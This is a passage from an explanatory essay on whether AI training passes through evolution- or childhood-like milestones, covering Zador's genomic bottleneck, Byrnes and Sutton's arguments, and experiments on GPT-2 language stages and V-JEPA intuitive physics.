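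Patel objected that evolution gave us a way to acquire knowledge rather than the knowledge itself, because our DNA is too small to describe a brain in detail. The neuroscientist Zador had calculated the gap in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ in total. Picking one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters. Each letter is one of four and can carry 2 bits, so the genome can hold about 6 × 10⁹ bits. The list would be about 600,000 times too long to fit.

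So the genome can only contain rules for wiring a brain, a limit that Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. He thinks it may be an advantage, since a short set of rules has to capture what is useful in many situations. Language models have no such limit. At two bytes per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 takes up 140 gigabytes, nearly 200 times as much as the genome, so pretraining can pass on facts as well as ways of learning.

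Karpathy partly accepted Patel's objection. He thinks pretraining does two separate things, picking up knowledge and forming general methods for solving problems. He suspects that too much knowledge may even hold models back, because they rely on it when they should be reasoning. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep only what he calls the "cognitive core". Nobody knows yet whether the two can be separated neatly.

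Zador pointed out that an animal's abilities come from two nested processes, evolution across generations and learning within a lifetime, whereas a network's training has to do the work of both. He suggested that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for it as supervised learning. He also proposed mouse-level intelligence as a milestone, and thought human intelligence might be only a small step beyond it. Language models can prove theorems, but they did not first pass through a stage at which they could do what a mouse does, such as build a nest or escape from a cat.

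### Passing a network through a bottleneck

Zador and three colleagues later tested the bottleneck idea on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024). They used a small "genomic" network to generate a larger one. Every neuron in the large network has a binary label. The small network receives the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Repeating this for every pair produces the large network.

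The researchers trained the large network on a task for a while, then trained the small one to reproduce the large network's connections. They used the small network's imperfect copy as the starting point for the next round, and repeated the process hundreds of times. For recognising handwritten digits, the large network had 636,010 parameters and the small one 1,973. The networks that the small one generated recognised 94% of the digits before any training of their own, compared with 98% for an ordinary fully trained network.

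The generated networks didn't learn faster, though. On photographs from CIFAR-10, one started at 76% accuracy instead of 10%, but then improved at the same rate as an ordinary network that had reached the same level. Generated networks also varied in how well they learned new tasks. One generated for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than a random network did. But when the researchers generated only the first layer of a photograph network and trained it on house numbers, it reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 when they copied that layer directly.

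In one experiment, a simulated cheetah earned rewards for running forwards. Ordinary training often produced cheetahs that tumbled along on their heads or slid on their backs. Networks that had gone through the bottleneck ran normally, and they adapted much faster than directly copied networks when the researchers increased gravity by 50%. The tricks apparently took too much information to fit through the bottleneck. A milestone that a system can pass by a trick might therefore be safer if the next system inherited only a compressed version of what the first had learned.

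These networks were small, and unlike natural evolution, the method used gradient descent throughout and passed on what each network had learned in its lifetime. The results show that a short description can encode a great deal of ability, but not that language models would improve if developers compressed them in the same way.

### Who designs the learner

If evolution's main achievement was a learning algorithm, engineers could try to find one by automatic search. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that they will write it themselves. In his preferred analogy, the program code corresponds to the genome and training to one individual's lifetime. Engineers then do evolution's work of designing the learning algorithm, so no large evolutionary search is needed.

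Byrnes argues that automatic search works best for things that are very complicated but quick to run. An image classifier has to capture what thousands of objects look like, but testing it on a picture takes only a fraction of a second. By contrast, a learning algorithm can rest on a few simple principles, but testing it may take weeks on a supercomputer. Byrnes expects each run of an early human-level learner to take at least weeks or months. At one run a month, ten years of search would allow only 120 tests, enough to adjust some settings but hardly enough to invent an algorithm. Programmers would do better to study each result and think of an improvement, as Turing's experimenter does.

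He adds that an algorithm found this way would run slowly. A neural network mostly multiplies tables of numbers, so to sort a list it would have to build a sorting method out of multiplications, which could take many orders of magnitude more computation than an ordinary sorting program.

So far, events have supported Byrnes on evolutionary search. People designed the transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, as well as the methods for training it. *Complex computation from developmental priors* (2023) says researchers have not managed to reproduce evolution's success at systematically discovering powerful brain architectures. AutoML-Zero did discover learning algorithms, but they were small and mostly familiar.

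Doya and Taniguchi (2019), in *Toward evolutionary and developmental intelligence*, had made the opposite prediction. They wanted agents to be able to survive and reproduce before learning anything people wanted them to do. In one of Doya's earlier projects, small robots recharged their own batteries and "mated" by exchanging software through infrared signals. Over 40 simulated generations, the robots evolved their own rewards for seeing a battery or another robot. Some colonies split into robots that mated only when fully charged and robots that mated often, even with low batteries.

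Doya and Taniguchi proposed starting evolution from designs that already work and letting robots copy learned skills from one another. They called evolution with these shortcuts the "most certain way" to build autonomous agents with human-level flexibility. Developers of language models achieved broad abilities first, without using this approach. But Doya and Taniguchi wanted agents that find their own goals, and a model that answers requests doesn't show that they were wrong about how to build them.

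Byrnes was less successful in predicting what ordinary training could produce. He doubted that it would give a system both extensive knowledge and a general ability to learn more without changing its parameters. He reasoned that the more a system knows at the start, the less it gains from learning during a task, so training would do little to develop this ability. He admitted that this was probably the weakest part of the argument.

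Language models learn within their context to some extent. If a prompt defines invented words, a model can use them correctly a few lines later. Karpathy thinks pretraining teaches this because the internet contains so many patterns that a model has to learn to continue unfamiliar ones. Byrnes knew that GPT-3 could do some of this, but expected its limited context to stop it from building up knowledge indefinitely. Longer contexts and saved notes have relaxed that limit without removing it. People designed the training algorithm, but the model's ability to learn within its context came out of training.

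### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019) gives a reason to distrust planned milestones in general. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI and repeatedly found the same pattern. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a system, which helps at first. Then progress levels off, and eventually a more general method that can use far more computation overtakes their system.

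In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. About 20 years later, programs succeeded at Go through search and learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words, sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, learned features replaced hand-written detectors for edges and shapes. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in only methods for discovering things, rather than what people have already discovered.

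A list of milestones from worm to person is the kind of knowledge Sutton warns about, and GoodAI's roadmap fits his pattern fairly well. But Sutton chose his examples, and one of them contains an exception. He notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small detector all over a picture. People built that in because an object looks much the same wherever it appears, and Zador uses it as an example of useful innate structure. A curriculum may also do less harm than built-in knowledge, since a designer can drop the lessons when they stop helping without changing the learner.

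It isn't obvious whether language models follow the lesson, because they use enormous amounts of computation but also take in a large part of what people have written. Patel asked Sutton about this in *Richard Sutton* in September 2025. Sutton said that adding more human knowledge does improve the models, but he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

Sutton's main objection is that a model trained on text has no goal. It learns what a person would say, but predicting text doesn't affect the world, and in ordinary use the model gets no feedback on whether it said the right thing. A squirrel acts, sees what happens and adjusts. Sutton thinks that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and that language is a thin layer on top.

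Patel replied that pretraining makes learning from experience possible, because a pretrained model gets some answers right and can learn from those. The earlier arithmetic about groups of eight answers supports him, because a model that almost never solves a problem has almost nothing to learn from. Sutton accepted that researchers can always start with human knowledge and add a more scalable method later, but he said that in practice they become attached to that knowledge and lose to people who started without it.

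In OpenAI's Universe project, Karpathy tried to train an agent to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Pressing keys at random almost never earned a reward, so the agent had almost nothing to learn from. Developers now train such agents on top of a language model, and he says the language model had to come first. Language made it easier for these agents to learn to act, whereas Brooks had expected reasoning and language to be fairly easy once a machine could sense and act.

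Later results favour Patel where answers are easy to check. Reinforcement learning has taken pretrained models from failing most research-level maths problems to solving nearly all of one difficult set. But Sutton had already treated mathematics as a different case, because a system can have the clear goal of finding a proof and doesn't need to learn how the physical world behaves.

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, shares Sutton's doubts. *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, September 2026) quotes him calling the models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. One of his alternatives is to have networks learn about the world by predicting video instead of text.

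### Milestones that nobody planned

Training might take a model through recognisable stages even if nobody planned them. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, trained 48 copies of a small GPT-2 model, each starting from different random parameters, on Wikipedia articles. Every 100 training steps, they gave each copy 96 tests. Most of these checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to a correct sentence than to a matching incorrect one.

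The copies tended to acquire skills in the same order, with an average correlation of 0.74 between the orders of any two copies. The researchers then compared three of the tests with the speech of 54 children aged between 18 months and 6 years. The children used simple sentences first, then questions, then relative clauses. The corresponding skills appeared in the same order in 46 of the 48 copies, compared with about eight expected by chance.

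However, the models didn't finish one stage before starting the next. For example, they didn't master questions before they began to learn relative clauses. Nearly all the skills they eventually learned began to improve within the first 300 steps, including the ones they learned last.

They also passed the last test partly by a shortcut. In "the cat of the lady is hungry", a model can choose "is" by matching it to "lady", the nearest noun, without finding the subject. When the nearest noun would give the wrong answer, the models did no better than chance on relative clauses. A larger GPT-2 trained on much more text got over 75% of these cases right. The matching order may also have a simple cause, since simple sentences are both easier and more common than relative clauses, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. All 48 copies had the same design and were trained on the same articles,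 so they are closer to a single observation than to 48 independent ones.

Training on video can teach a neural network some of what infants know about objects. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) studied V-JEPA, a network based on LeCun's ideas. V-JEPA learns by predicting hidden parts of a video. It predicts a learned summary of those parts rather than every pixel, and the summary can leave out unpredictable details such as the movement of individual leaves.

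The researchers tested V-JEPA much as psychologists test babies, by showing it pairs of videos that differed in one event. For example, a ball rolled behind a screen and came out again in one video but never reappeared in the other. They used the size of V-JEPA's prediction errors as a measure of surprise. On a test called IntPhys, the errors were larger for the impossible video in 98% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Even a version trained on 128 hours of video did better than chance.

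This is evidence that a way of representing objects doesn't have to be built in, contrary to what the core-knowledge view would suggest. It doesn't fit Piaget's account well either, since V-JEPA never handled anything. But it shows only that a network can learn this from watching, not that babies do. V-JEPA also scored only 66% and 62% on two other tests, and it showed no significant gain over untrained networks on collisions or on the fact that solid objects can't pass through each other.

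Garrido and colleagues also tested two 2024 models that handle both text and video, and both scored close to chance. The 2025 study of 230 such models, described earlier, similarly found them weaker on abilities that children acquire early than on later ones. People write a great deal about algebra and law but rarely mention that a hidden ball still exists. The order in which a system acquires abilities therefore seems to depend heavily on its training data. If so, the order in which children acquire them is useful for finding gaps in a model but is a poor guide to what the model will learn next.

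### Are the training phases milestones?

One could argue that developers have been using staged training all along. They pretrain a model, teach it to follow instructions, and then give it difficult problems. The order matters because, as expected in staged training, each phase makes rewards in the next one common enough to learn from. In the last phase, methods such as DAPO also adjust the difficulty of the problems, which is effectively a curriculum.

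Language model training resembles the original proposal only in part, though. Turing's successors wanted to reward a series of abilities, while the phases of language model training are different ways of teaching. During pretraining, a model improves at arithmetic, grammar and storytelling in parallel. Developers test it along the way, but they usually plan the length of pretraining around the available text and computation, not around when the model masters a particular skill. They also didn't take the order of the phases from evolution or childhood. As Karpathy's experience shows, researchers tried to train agents first and went back to language when that failed.

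The argument for designed milestones assumed that someone would have to know which abilities lead to intelligence. Pretraining removes much of the need for this knowledge because people's writing contains examples of those abilities at every level, from nursery rhymes to research papers. Gradient descent can improve a model on whichever abilities it is ready to learn. In the experiments on image classifiers, networks similarly learned the easy pictures first, whatever order the designers chose.

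This shortcut was available only because evolution and human culture had already gone through the longer process. In the Karpathy interview, Patel mentions an argument by Quintin Pope that people seem to have had brains like ours 60,000 years ago but began farming only about 10,000 years ago. In between, they had to build up knowledge and ways of passing it on. A language model gets the results of that process in its training data. We can therefore learn little from its success about how hard it would be to get from a worm to a person without such data.

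Pretraining also helps less with problems that nobody has solved, because there are no written solutions to imitate. Reinforcement learning can go further where a program can check the result, as it has in mathematics. In other fields, developers still have to find tasks that a model can almost do and a reliable way to judge its attempts, which is much the same problem milestone designers had.
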